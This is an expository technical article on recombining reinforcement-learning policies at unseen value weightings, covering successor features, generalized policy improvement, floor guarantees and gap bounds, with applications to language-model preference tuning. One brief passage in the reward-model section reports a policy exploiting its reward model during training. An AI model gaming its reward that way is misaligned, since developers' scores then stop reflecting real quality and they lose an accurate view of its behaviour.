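# Guarantees for policies recombined under value weightings they were not trained on

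## Policies, value weightings and what a guarantee can promise

Policy recombination is a family of machine-learning methods that build a new policy, or decision rule, from existing ones. A developer trains several policies, each for its own balance between goals such as speed, cost and safety. When the balance changes, the developer combines these policies instead of training another one. Researchers have proved various properties of the combined policy, some for small simulated worlds and some for language models, and the proofs differ widely in what they cover.

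### States, actions and weighted reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard model, a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step brings a reward, a single number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9 and to 100 with γ = 0.99. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. An optimal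 policy has the highest expected discounted total from every state.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example with three goals. A commuter goes from home to the office and always buys coffee on the way. One route has length 4 and passes a cafe with 3-star coffee and 5-star food. On a morning when the commuter is late and has already eaten, distance matters 50% more than coffee and food does not matter, so the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3. On a hungry morning, food matters as much as coffee and the other weights stay the same, so the same route is worth 2.

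In general the reward is r = φ · w, that is, φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … with one term per goal. The features φ are the measured quantities (distance, coffee, food), and the value weighting w is the list of numbers that set how much each one counts. Any single reward can be written this way if the reward itself is one of the features. The form becomes restrictive when goals change, because a new goal must be a new weighting of features that somebody already measures. If the commuter starts to mind traffic noise and nobody recorded noise, no w expresses the new preference exactly. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, count this mismatch as a separate source of error in their bounds.

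Work on language models usually restricts the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the set of all such weightings is called the weight simplex. For two goals it is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle. At each corner, one goal has all the weight. The late commuter's weighting fits if we treat distance as a negative feature and divide the weights by their sum, 2.5, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). The division rescales every total without changing which route is best. However, weights on the simplex can't turn something wanted into something to avoid. Barreto and colleagues allow any real numbers as weights. In their navigation experiment, they drew each object's reward from between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next.

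### Why weightings change after training

The 2016 paper gives two examples of how the value weighting w can change. An animal wants water more when it is thirsty, and a factory with a stable production line faces new prices every month, with each price list giving a new w. With language models, the obvious reason for w to change is that users differ. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and elk. At equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

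The weighting can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes human raters who scored a model in training on nine attributes every two weeks. While the model was weak, "coverage" (answering every part of the request) had the most weight in the raters' overall preferences. As the model improved, coverage lost weight and "focus" gained it. The developers were estimating w from these ratings, and their estimate became outdated as the model changed.

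Nobody can train a policy for every point of the simplex, because there are infinitely many, and even a coarse grid takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues measured this for LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two goals. Eleven training runs, one for each weighting in steps of 0.1, took 101.94 GPU hours, while a single model that receives the weighting in its prompt took 8.95. A grid with the same spacing has 66 points for three goals and 1,001 for five. Large models need far more compute for each run: Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for Beam on about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, which is too much to repeat for a user preference such as shorter answers.

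So developers store a few policies, the component policies, and recombine them at an unseen weighting, meaning one for which nobody trained a component. There are four main ways to do it:

- Choose among the stored policies: in each state, take the action with the highest action value under any of them, a rule known as generalized policy improvement.
- Mix their probabilities: run the stored models side by side and blend the probabilities they give to each next action.
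- Average their parameters: build one network whose internal numbers are weighted averages of those in the stored networks.
- Condition one model on the weighting: train it on many values of w and supply the wanted one as an input.

Unlike the other methods, conditioning keeps no separate components. It belongs here because it raises the same doubt about weightings that training did not cover.

### Three kinds of promise

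"Guarantee" can mean quite different things for a recombined policy, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

- A floor guarantee is a proof that the recombined policy earns at least as much weighted reward as every component. If the best stored route is worth 2 this morning, the recombined one is worth 2 or more.
- A gap bound is a proof that the recombined policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most a stated amount. If the best route on the whole map is worth 3 and the bound is 1.5, the recombined route is worth at least 1.5.
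- A behaviour limit is a proof that a specified unwanted outcome occurs at most at a stated rate. The commuter arrives after nine on no more than one morning in a hundred.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the floor and the gap bound together as the two known results for generalized policy improvement. The floor guarantees that the new policy is no worse than any stored policy, and the gap bound limits its shortfall according to how far the new task is from the old ones. If every stored route is worth −20 today, the floor permits −20. A tight gap bound rules that out, but a loose one can permit a value below that of every stored route, which the floor excludes.

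Floor guarantees and gap bounds apply to a policy's total weighted reward, not to how the policy earns it. On the hungry morning, the familiar route is worth 2. A shortcut of length 2 across a railway line, with 5-star coffee and nothing to eat, is also worth (−1.5 × 2) + 5 + 0 = 2. The two routes therefore meet or fail the same guarantees about total reward, unless crossing the line is itself a feature with a negative weight.

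A behaviour limit would cover every request within its stated assumptions, including untested ones, so good test results don't establish one either. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm. These figures are useful, but they were measured on a particular set of requests.

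### The tested envelope

Without a behaviour limit, developers rely on testing, and the natural approach is to test stored components one at a time. These tests produce the tested envelope, which consists of the situations the components reached and the rate at which each behaviour occurred.

Even in the commuting example, a recombined policy can behave in a way that never appeared when the stored policies were tested. Suppose the commuter knows a route through cafe A, a route through cafe B, and a long one that goes through the park to cafe A and then on to cafe B. With weights of −1.5 for distance and 1 each for coffee and food, choosing afresh at every stop takes the commuter from home straight to cafe A, as on the first route, and then on to cafe B, as on the park route. None of the three stored policies produces that walk, so testing them separately would have covered each leg but never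 the whole walk. The new walk is the best one on the map for those weights, but the method would work the same way if the result were unwelcome.

Companies already test components separately when building language models. Reflection AI trained one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, evaluated each independently, and then merged them by training a third model to imitate whichever expert suited the task. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the same approach in *MOPD*, with separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and used it for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Strictly, this is new training rather than recombination, but it shows why the envelope matters in practice. Independent development is one of the method's advertised advantages, yet the refusal rates quoted above still had to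 come from tests of the finished model.

### How language models acquire their policies

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Choosing a token appends it to that text, so the only randomness in the next state comes from the model's sampling. The model receives a single reward, when the response is complete.

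The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the next phase, post-training, into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on human judgements, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Value weightings apply mostly at the preference stage, which has goals, such as helpfulness, that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

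A reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to score responses, replaces the formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of this method. The researchers collected human choices among four candidate texts, fitted a reward model to those choices, rescaled its scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and trained the language model to write text that scored highly. With several goals, a developer can train one reward model for each, treat their scores as the features φ, and use r = φ · w as before.

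The trouble is that a reward model makes mistakes, and training against it finds them. In Reflection AI's first attempt at training for conversational quality, results on a held-out evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The 2019 recipe already had a safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the rationale: the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable. For a prompt x and possible responses y, training then tries to maximise

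J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they differ more. The strength β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution:

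π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the derivative for each response's probability to zero. *EXACT* (2026) adds that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave, and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The proof in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) is shorter. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β log(π_opt / π_ref) + β log Z. Put that into J and the reference model cancels:

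J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so π_opt is the best policy. The same equation implies that any other policy falls short on this objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_opt.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a joking one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The probability of the joking answer rises to about 45% with β = 1, and to about 86% with β = 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The overall size of w therefore matters here, although it made no difference to the commuter's choice of route, and this is a good reason to keep the weights summing to one. A response to which the reference model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This offers limited protection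 against strange responses, because language models usually give every token some probability, however small, and a high enough reward can then outweigh the penalty.

The formula differs from a model that anyone can run in two ways. First, Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^518 different responses of 100 tokens, too many to list when computing π_opt. Training approximates π_opt by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, so a proof that starts from the formula applies to the trained model only as far as that approximation is good. Second, the formula gives probabilities for whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time, so the token-by-token version needs to account for how the rest of the response is likely to go.

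## Choosing among stored policies with successor features

An action value learned for one weighting is hard to reuse for another because it is a single number with the old weights multiplied in. Barreto and colleagues solved this in their 2016 paper by storing a separate total for each goal and applying the weights only when the agent chooses an action. They also proved a lower bound on the performance of the policy that chooses this way.

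### One vector for every weighting

Put r = φ · w into the definition of the action value, and write φ(t) for the features measured t steps from now:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ(0)·w + γ φ(1)·w + γ² φ(2)·w + … ]

= E[ φ(0) + γ φ(1) + γ² φ(2) + … ] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

The weights w can be moved outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, ψ, is a list with one entry per goal. Each entry is the expected discounted total of that goal's feature after taking action a in state s and then following π. These totals are the successor features of π, and they do not depend on w.

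The commuter's familiar route has ψ = (4, 3, 5) for distance, coffee and food. We leave out discounting, which is harmless because the walk ends. The route's values of −3 on the late morning and 2 on the hungry morning both come from this list, and computing its value for any other morning takes three more multiplications.

The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993. For each state s, Dayan's method stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state s⁺, with later visits discounted:

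M^π(s, s⁺) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s⁺} ]

The term in curly brackets is 1 when the agent is in s⁺ at step t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and summing the results gives the value of s. This representation has one feature per state, so a world with a million states needs a million entries for each state. Successor features need only one entry per goal, and they also work when states are continuous, such as positions in a room.

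An agent can learn ψ without waiting for whole episodes to finish, because ψ satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses a long-run total through the next step:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Suppose the first leg of the commuter's route has length 1 and passes no cafe, and the totals from the next corner onward are (3, 3, 5). Then ψ at home is (1, 0, 0) + (3, 3, 5) = (4, 3, 5). Action values satisfy the same equation with the reward in place of φ, so any method that learns action values can learn ψ.

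Without ψ, the approach would hardly be worthwhile. Barreto and colleagues point out that re-evaluating every old policy under a new reward takes effort that could go into training a new policy, and the old ones may turn out to be mediocre. With ψ stored, re-evaluation takes only a few multiplications. If w is not given, the agent can estimate it by regressing observed rewards on observed features.

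### Taking the best stored action

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) then only requires computing ψ · w for each stored policy and each action in the current state. For example, a state might have two actions, a and b, with two goals and two stored policies.

| Component and first action | ψ | Value at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Value at w = (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, action a | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
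| Policy 1, action b | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Policy 2, action a | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Policy 2, action b | (0, 5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

At equal weights the highest value is 2.5, so GPI takes b. At (0.7, 0.3) it is 2.8, so GPI takes a. For weights (x, 1 − x), GPI takes a when 4x is greater than 5(1 − x), which happens when x is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

The value 2.5 is what the agent would get by taking b and then following policy 2 from then on. GPI doesn't commit to policy 2, because it repeats the comparison in the next state and may switch to the other policy. It's not obvious that an agent that keeps switching will do as well as one that follows a single policy.

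### Why choosing afresh never costs reward

It does at least as well. If π is the GPI policy and the stored values are exact, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a)

This extends Richard Bellman's classic policy improvement theorem, which covers a single old policy, to any number of them.

Write Qmax(s, a) for the right-hand side. The proof uses the Bellman operator of the new policy, T^π, which turns any table of values f into another:

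T^π f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) f(s′, π(s′))

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Raising entries of f never lowers an entry of T^π f. Repeatedly applying T^π to any starting table makes it converge to Q^π, because each application multiplies the largest difference from Q^π by at most γ.

1. Apply T^π to Qmax. In each next state s′, π takes the action with the highest Qmax, so the result is r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max_b Qmax(s′, b).
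2. Pick any component π_i. The maximum over b is at least Qmax(s′, π_i(s′)), the entry for the action that π_i would take.
3. That entry is at least Q^{π_i}(s′, π_i(s′)), because Qmax is the largest of the component values.
4. Substituting this lower value into the sum gives exactly Q^{π_i}(s, a). So T^π Qmax(s, a) ≥ Q^{π_i}(s, a) for every i, and therefore T^π Qmax ≥ Qmax.
5. Apply T^π to both sides again and again. The order is preserved, so the sequence Qmax, T^π Qmax, T^π T^π Qmax, … never falls. It converges to Q^π, so Q^π ≥ Qmax.

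The table Qmax gives the value of taking an action and then committing to the best component. T^π Qmax gives the value of choosing afresh once more before committing, and each further application of T^π postpones the commitment by another step. Postponing it once can't lower the value, because staying with the same component is always an option, so postponing it forever can't lower the value either.

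The floor holds at every unseen weighting, including those with negative weights, because it does not depend on how the component policies were trained or for which weightings. It does require that φ · w is the actual reward, that actions have the same effects as when the agent learned ψ, and that the values are exact.

For GPI to do strictly better than every component, no single component can dominate. Barreto and colleagues require two states such that no component has the highest value in both. Every component then falls short of Qmax in at least one of them, and the GPI policy beats it there. The agent gains from its starting point only if it reaches a state where switching components increases its return, as the commuter did by taking one stored route to cafe A and another from there to cafe B. If one component is best everywhere, GPI reduces to the case covered by Bellman's theorem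 and may still improve on that component.

The GPI policy for a fixed weighting w is at least as good as every component policy, so if it is stored too, the components are redundant at w. They are worth keeping because w may change.

### What estimation errors cost

Stored values are estimates in practice. If each of them is within ε of the truth, the guarantee becomes

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

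The proof follows the same steps with the estimated maximum in place of Qmax, from which it differs by at most ε. Going from estimated to true values in the next state loses up to γε, and going back to estimates loses up to ε, so each application of T^π can lower the table by up to (1 + γ)ε. With discounting, these losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ). Adding ε for the initial difference between the estimated and true maximum gives a total of 2ε / (1 − γ).

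For ε = 0.1, the penalty is 2 with γ = 0.9 and 20 with γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so an error of 0.1% of that range can lower the policy's value by up to 20% of the range. This is a worst case. An error matters only where it changes the chosen action, and in the table above, errors below 0.25 can't change the choice at equal weights.

Overestimates are the main danger, because taking a maximum tends to select them. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues kept refining the successor features ψ of whichever component had the highest value estimate. In another, they shifted all rewards to be positive so that untrained networks would not be selected by accident.

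ε also depends on the weighting, because the value estimate multiplies any error in ψ by w. Suppose an estimate of ψ is 0.5 too high for the first goal and 0.5 too low for the second. The errors cancel at (0.5, 0.5), but the value is 0.2 too high at (0.7, 0.3) and 0.5 too high at (1, 0). A developer who checks values at one weighting has not established ε for another, and would do better to check ψ for each goal separately.

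### Experiments with navigation and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated square with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The twelve objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps a new task began, with new rewards for each class, and the agent faced 250 tasks in a row. Four features recorded contact with each class and with the goal. After every task the agent stored its current ψ and began learning another.

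The comparison methods were Q-learning, which learned each task from scratch, and probabilistic policy reuse, which picked one old policy per episode according to past scores and followed it part of the time. Over 30 runs, the average return with successor features and GPI was more than double that of policy reuse, which in turn was about double that of Q-learning. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried 27 settings for policy reuse and 9 for their own method.

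With GPI switched off, the agent still began ahead of policy reuse, since even a single stored ψ gives a useful starting estimate when the reward changes, but the two later levelled out at about the same performance. With GPI on, the agent stayed ahead throughout, which is good evidence that recombination produced the lasting advantage. Irrelevant features and random noise in φ reduced the returns gradually. However, the agent kept learning within each task, so the returns reflect both recombined and newly learned skill and are not a direct test of the floor.

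The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on 4 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers tracked its performance on all 12. The baseline was a deep Q-network, a standard neural-network version of Q-learning, which received the target's coordinates as input. The successor-feature agent quickly came close to optimal on the training targets. It also improved on the other 8, although it had no policy specialised for any of them. Only the weightings for those 8 were new to the agent, since φ contained the distance to each of the 12 targets and the agent had learned to predict all those distances.

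*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) reports a harder test. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room and saw only an 84 × 84 pixel first-person image. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task was defined by four numbers, one reward for each type of object. The agent trained on four base tasks, each with a positive reward for one type, and was then tested on nine tasks with positive, negative or mixed rewards.

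One version of the agent learned only the four weights in a test task, and it performed well almost at once. The baselines had the same network architecture but had to learn a new policy, and in some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed it. The transferred policies also did well with negative rewards, sometimes much better than the baselines, although no base task had included such rewards. Another version used GPI while learning a specialised policy for the test task. When all rewards were positive, it kept switching between the stored policies. When some were negative, it gradually came to rely on the specialised policy and its results improved, so the stored policies alone were not optimal in those tasks.

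Barreto and colleagues also describe a case in which the features are adequate and GPI still does badly. If the rewards in all four base tasks are negative, the best policy in each is to stand still, even though the same features can express every test task. On a test task with positive rewards, GPI then evaluates each possible step as if it would stand still afterward, so moving has a higher estimated value than standing still only when an object is one step away. GPI is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policies, but those policies do nothing. Barreto and colleagues left open the question of how to choose base tasks that avoid this.

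### Predicting policies that nobody stored

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces a growing store of separate policies with one network that predicts ψ for a whole family of policies. It labels each policy with the weighting z for which that policy is optimal. The network takes a state, an action and z, and outputs an estimate ψ̃(s, a, z). The policy's estimated value under the current weighting w is ψ̃(s, a, z) · w. Since z and w can differ, the network can evaluate a policy under a weighting other than the one for which it is optimal.

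GPI can then compare any set of labels. If the set contains only w, the agent follows the policy that the network predicts is best for the new weighting, and success depends on how well the network interpolates between the weightings it trained on. If the set contains the training weightings, the result is essentially GPI over stored policies. The set can also contain both w and the training weightings.

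This flexibility makes ε larger and harder to measure. A developer can run a stored policy and compare the predicted totals with the actual ones. For a label that training never covered, ε also includes the network's interpolation error, which the developer may have no data to measure. Borsa and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy using one term that depends on the distance from the new weighting to the nearest label and another that depends on the largest prediction error across all the labels. Adding a label can therefore reduce the distance term and increase the error term.

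In the table's example, suppose the network predicts that the policy optimal at (0.5, 0.5) would collect totals of (3, 4) after action a. Those totals are worth 3.5, more than the 2.5 for b, so GPI chooses a. If the prediction is right, the agent gains 1.0 over the best stored policy. If the true totals are (2, 2), a is worth only 2.0, and the agent has passed up b, which is worth at least 2.5.

### Where the method stands in zero-shot reinforcement learning

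These methods belong to zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without knowing its eventual reward function and must then act well on a new one with no further training or planning. Di Ventura and colleagues classify successor features with GPI as compositional, because the agent assembles values from stored parts, and as reward-free, because learning ψ for a given policy involves no reward. The universal version has to sample weightings during training, but it can then act on a new weighting without a search, whereas GPI needs more computation as the number of stored policies grows.

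The researchers compared the errors of these methods in a four-room grid with 104 cells, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. GPI over stored policies had a much smaller approximation error than universal successor features, since it fits each policy separately. However, as the researchers added features without adding policies, the stored policies covered the possible weightings less well, and this poor coverage became GPI's main source of error. Total error was similar for all the methods. A developer who needs a guarantee can still measure the stored version more easily, because its policies already exist and can be run.

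Some methods aim to cover every reward, not just weighted sums of chosen features. They use the successor measure, which extends Dayan's visit counts to continuous states and to state–action pairs. The full table is too large to store for most problems, so forward–backward representations approximate each entry by the dot product of two short vectors of length d. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state–action pairs, which is 416 for a grid of 104 cells and four actions. With a smaller d, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Successor features avoid this problem by covering fewer rewards. They need only d totals per action to give exact values when the reward is a weighted sum of the d features.

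Forward–backward methods are also hard to train because the policy and the representation depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues showed that the corresponding operator does not reliably shrink differences by the factor γ, so the convergence argument in step 5 of the GPI proof does not apply here. In a world with three states and three actions, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. They then learned the successor measure of one fixed policy and improved on that policy once. This version converged in the small example and scored 24% higher on average than the original on ten larger benchmarks. It amounts to GPI with a single component policy, so any floor is that policy's value.

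All of these results assume that the effects of actions don't change. If roadworks lengthen the commuter's route from 4 to 7, the stored ψ is wrong under every weighting. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the gap bound to such changes by adding terms that grow with the difference between the old and new transition probabilities and are zero when the two agree. The paper also describes a network trained to handle changes in both rewards and transitions. On grid tasks with unseen combinations, the network chose correct actions 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor feature network.

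A different limitation concerns what the stored totals describe. The ψ behind GPI's choice is a forecast for following one component from then on, while the agent may change components at the next step. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact forecast for a simple kind of switching. Suppose the agent follows a policy μ that aims for state g, and changes to π when it gets there. Its expected discounted visits to any state x, starting from s, are

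M^μ(s, x) + [ M^μ(s, g) / M^μ(g, g) ] · ( M^π(g, x) − M^μ(g, x) )

The fraction is the average discount when the agent reaches g, for example 0.81 if it always arrives after two steps and γ = 0.9. The formula takes the visits under μ and replaces those after g with the visits under π. It covers one switch at a known state, whereas GPI can switch at every step. For GPI, the stored ψ give a lower bound on the weighted total but don't predict how much of each feature the agent will accumulate.

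## How far from optimal at an unseen weighting

The floor guarantee compares the GPI policy only with its own components, so it holds even when all of them stand still. Theorem 2 in the same 2016 paper by Barreto and colleagues compares the GPI policy with the best possible policy for the new weighting. It bounds the shortfall by an amount that depends on how close the new weighting is to one that already has a policy. Later work has mostly tried to tighten this bound or to choose components for which the shortfall is zero.

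### The bound and its proof

Let w be an unseen weighting, and let each component π_j be optimal for its own weighting w_j. If the stored values are within ε of the truth, then for every state and action

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

Q* is the value of the best policy for w, and Q^π is the value of the GPI policy, both under the weights w. The term ‖w − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the weight vectors w and w_j, and φ_max is the greatest length the feature vector can have in a single step.

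The proof compares values under w with values under w_j.

1. Let δ be the largest difference that the change from w_j to w can make to the reward of one step, and let Δ be the largest difference between the optimal values under the two weightings. By the Bellman equation, Δ consists of at most δ from the current step and γΔ from the next state. So Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ).
2. The same argument applies to a single fixed policy. The value of π_j under w differs from its value under w_j by at most δ/(1 − γ).
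3. Since π_j is optimal for w_j, the two differences add up. Under w, π_j falls short of the best policy by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).
4. By the floor guarantee, the GPI policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than π_j.
5. The reward difference in one step is φ · (w − w_j), which can't exceed φ_max · ‖w − w_j‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This works for every component, so we may use the nearest one.

The proof uses GPI only in step 4, and only for its lower bound on the combined policy's value. With exact values, an agent that always followed the nearest component policy would have the same bound, so the theorem doesn't measure any benefit from switching between policies.

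The proof also requires each component to be optimal for its own weighting, which is hard to verify for a policy learned by a neural network. If π_j falls short of optimal by η at w_j, the same proof works with η added to the right-hand side.

### What the number means

With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1, exact values and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. At a distance of 0.1 from the nearest trained weighting, the bound on the gap from optimal is 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20. At a distance of 0.5 it is 100, which every policy satisfies.

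As a share of the possible range of returns, the bound is always twice the distance, so a smaller discount factor doesn't help. With γ = 0.9, the bound at distance 0.1 is only 2, but returns can't exceed 10. Moving from equal weights to (0.6, 0.4) is a distance of 0.14, so the bound allows a loss of 28% of the range. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) allows 57%. If a developer has trained only the two corner policies, for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the theorem guarantees nothing at equal weights, because the distance to either corner is 0.71 and the bound exceeds the whole range.

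A small example loses nearly as much as the limit allows, so a better proof could not lower the limit much. The example has two rooms, A and B. Each step spent staying in B collects one unit of goal 1, and every other step, including walking between the rooms, collects one unit of goal 2. At equal weights every step earns 0.5, so every policy is optimal. Suppose the stored policy stays in A and walks back there whenever it is in B. Now the weights change to (0.6, 0.4), with γ = 0.99. The best policy walks to B and stays, for a return of 0.4 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.8. GPI evaluates the walk to B by assuming that the stored policy then walks straight back, so walking to B and staying in A both have a value of 40. If GPI breaks the tie by staying in A, it loses 19.8.

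The theorem allows a loss of up to 28.3 in this case. If the proof skips step 5 and uses the actual reward difference, δ = 0.1, the bound is 20, almost exactly the actual loss. Nemecek and Parr (2021) likewise conclude in *Policy Caches with Successor Features* that the bound is not far from the best possible for someone who knows only the reward functions. It is still very loose in ordinary cases, because the loss in most environments is smaller than in the two rooms. A tighter bound requires information about the stored policies.

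The argument adapts easily to other settings. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) applies it to two-player games, with δ taken over both players' moves. Nikulski and colleagues' bound also covers changed transitions. It has one extra term for the change itself and a second because their stored totals use the new transitions only for the first step and the old ones after that.

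### Rewards that the features cannot express

Theorem 2 assumes that the new reward is exactly φ · w. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues dropped this assumption. Let r be any reward at all, and let r̂ be a weighted sum of the features that stands in for it. If the agent applies GPI to r̂, its shortfall under the real reward r is at most

2/(1 − γ) · ( max |r − r̂| + min_j max |r̂ − r_j| + ε )

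where r_j is the reward for which component j is optimal. The second term is the old distance, expressed in rewards instead of weights. The first is the misfit, and it vanishes when the features can express r exactly. Suppose traffic noise changes the commuter's reward by up to 0.05 per step and no feature records it. With γ = 0.99, the misfit adds 10 to the bound, and storing more policies doesn't reduce it.

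The same paper offers a way to avoid designing features by hand. If the base tasks include enough independent weightings, their rewards can serve as the features and still express every reward that the original features could. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action value for one of the base tasks.

For some quite simple preferences the misfit makes the bound useless. Suppose the commuter likes coffee at a medium temperature, with a reward of 1 at φ = 0.5 and 0 at φ = 0 and φ = 1. Even with a constant term, the best straight line through these points is wrong by 0.5 somewhere, so the bound covers the whole range of returns. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, make this criticism with a bell-shaped reward, and their remedy is to store more than the expected total of each feature. For every possible value of the feature list, they store how often it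 will occur, with later occurrences discounted:

ξ^π(s, a, φ) = Σ_k γ^k · p(φ occurs at step k | s, a, π)

The action value for any reward function R(φ), linear or not, is the sum of R(φ) · ξ^π(s, a, φ) over all φ, or an integral if the features are continuous. If the reward depends only on the features, a gap bound of the usual form follows without a misfit term. In this bound, the distance between two tasks is the average difference between their rewards over the features likely to occur after an action, taken at the state and action where that average is largest.

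Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested this in a four-room world where each object was a box or a triangle, coloured orange or blue. In one series of 300 tasks, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward. Separate weights for colour and shape can't represent rewards that are positive for orange boxes and blue triangles but negative for the other two combinations. The new method outperformed ordinary successor features both in this series and in one with linear rewards.

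The method needs a larger table than ψ, with over a million entries instead of 20 for twenty yes-or-no features, because it needs one for each combination of feature values. For discrete features, it is equivalent to ordinary successor features with one feature per combination, so GPI works as before. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies GPI to a library of ξ-functions in this way.

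### Covering the weightings with trained policies

The bound depends on the distance to the nearest trained weighting, so keeping that distance small everywhere keeps the bound tight. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the relevant weightings with balls centred on the trained ones. The theorem then guarantees a maximum shortfall for every weighting covered, including those not used in training. If memory is limited, they suggest storing a new policy only if its weighting is further than some threshold from all the others, or overwriting the policy with the nearest weighting when the store is full.

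The number of trained policies needed for a tight bound grows quickly with the number of goals. To keep the bound within 10% of the range, with φ_max = 1, every weighting on the simplex must lie within 0.05 of a trained one. Two goals require 15 policies. For more goals, dividing the volume of the simplex by the volume of a ball of radius 0.05 gives a minimum of 111 policies for three goals, 637 for four, 3,021 for five and more than 1.3 million for ten.

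Most of those policies would be redundant, since one policy is often optimal for a wide range of weightings. Suppose only four policies are available, with expected totals on two goals of (10, 0), (0, 10), (7, 7) and (4, 8) from the starting state. For weights (x, 1 − x), the first is best when x is above 0.7, the second when x is below 0.3, and the third in between. The fourth is never best, so the first three are enough for weighted sums. Someone with a non-linear preference, such as "at least 8 of goal 2 and then as much of goal 1 as possible", might still choose the fourth, because no other policy beats it on both goals.

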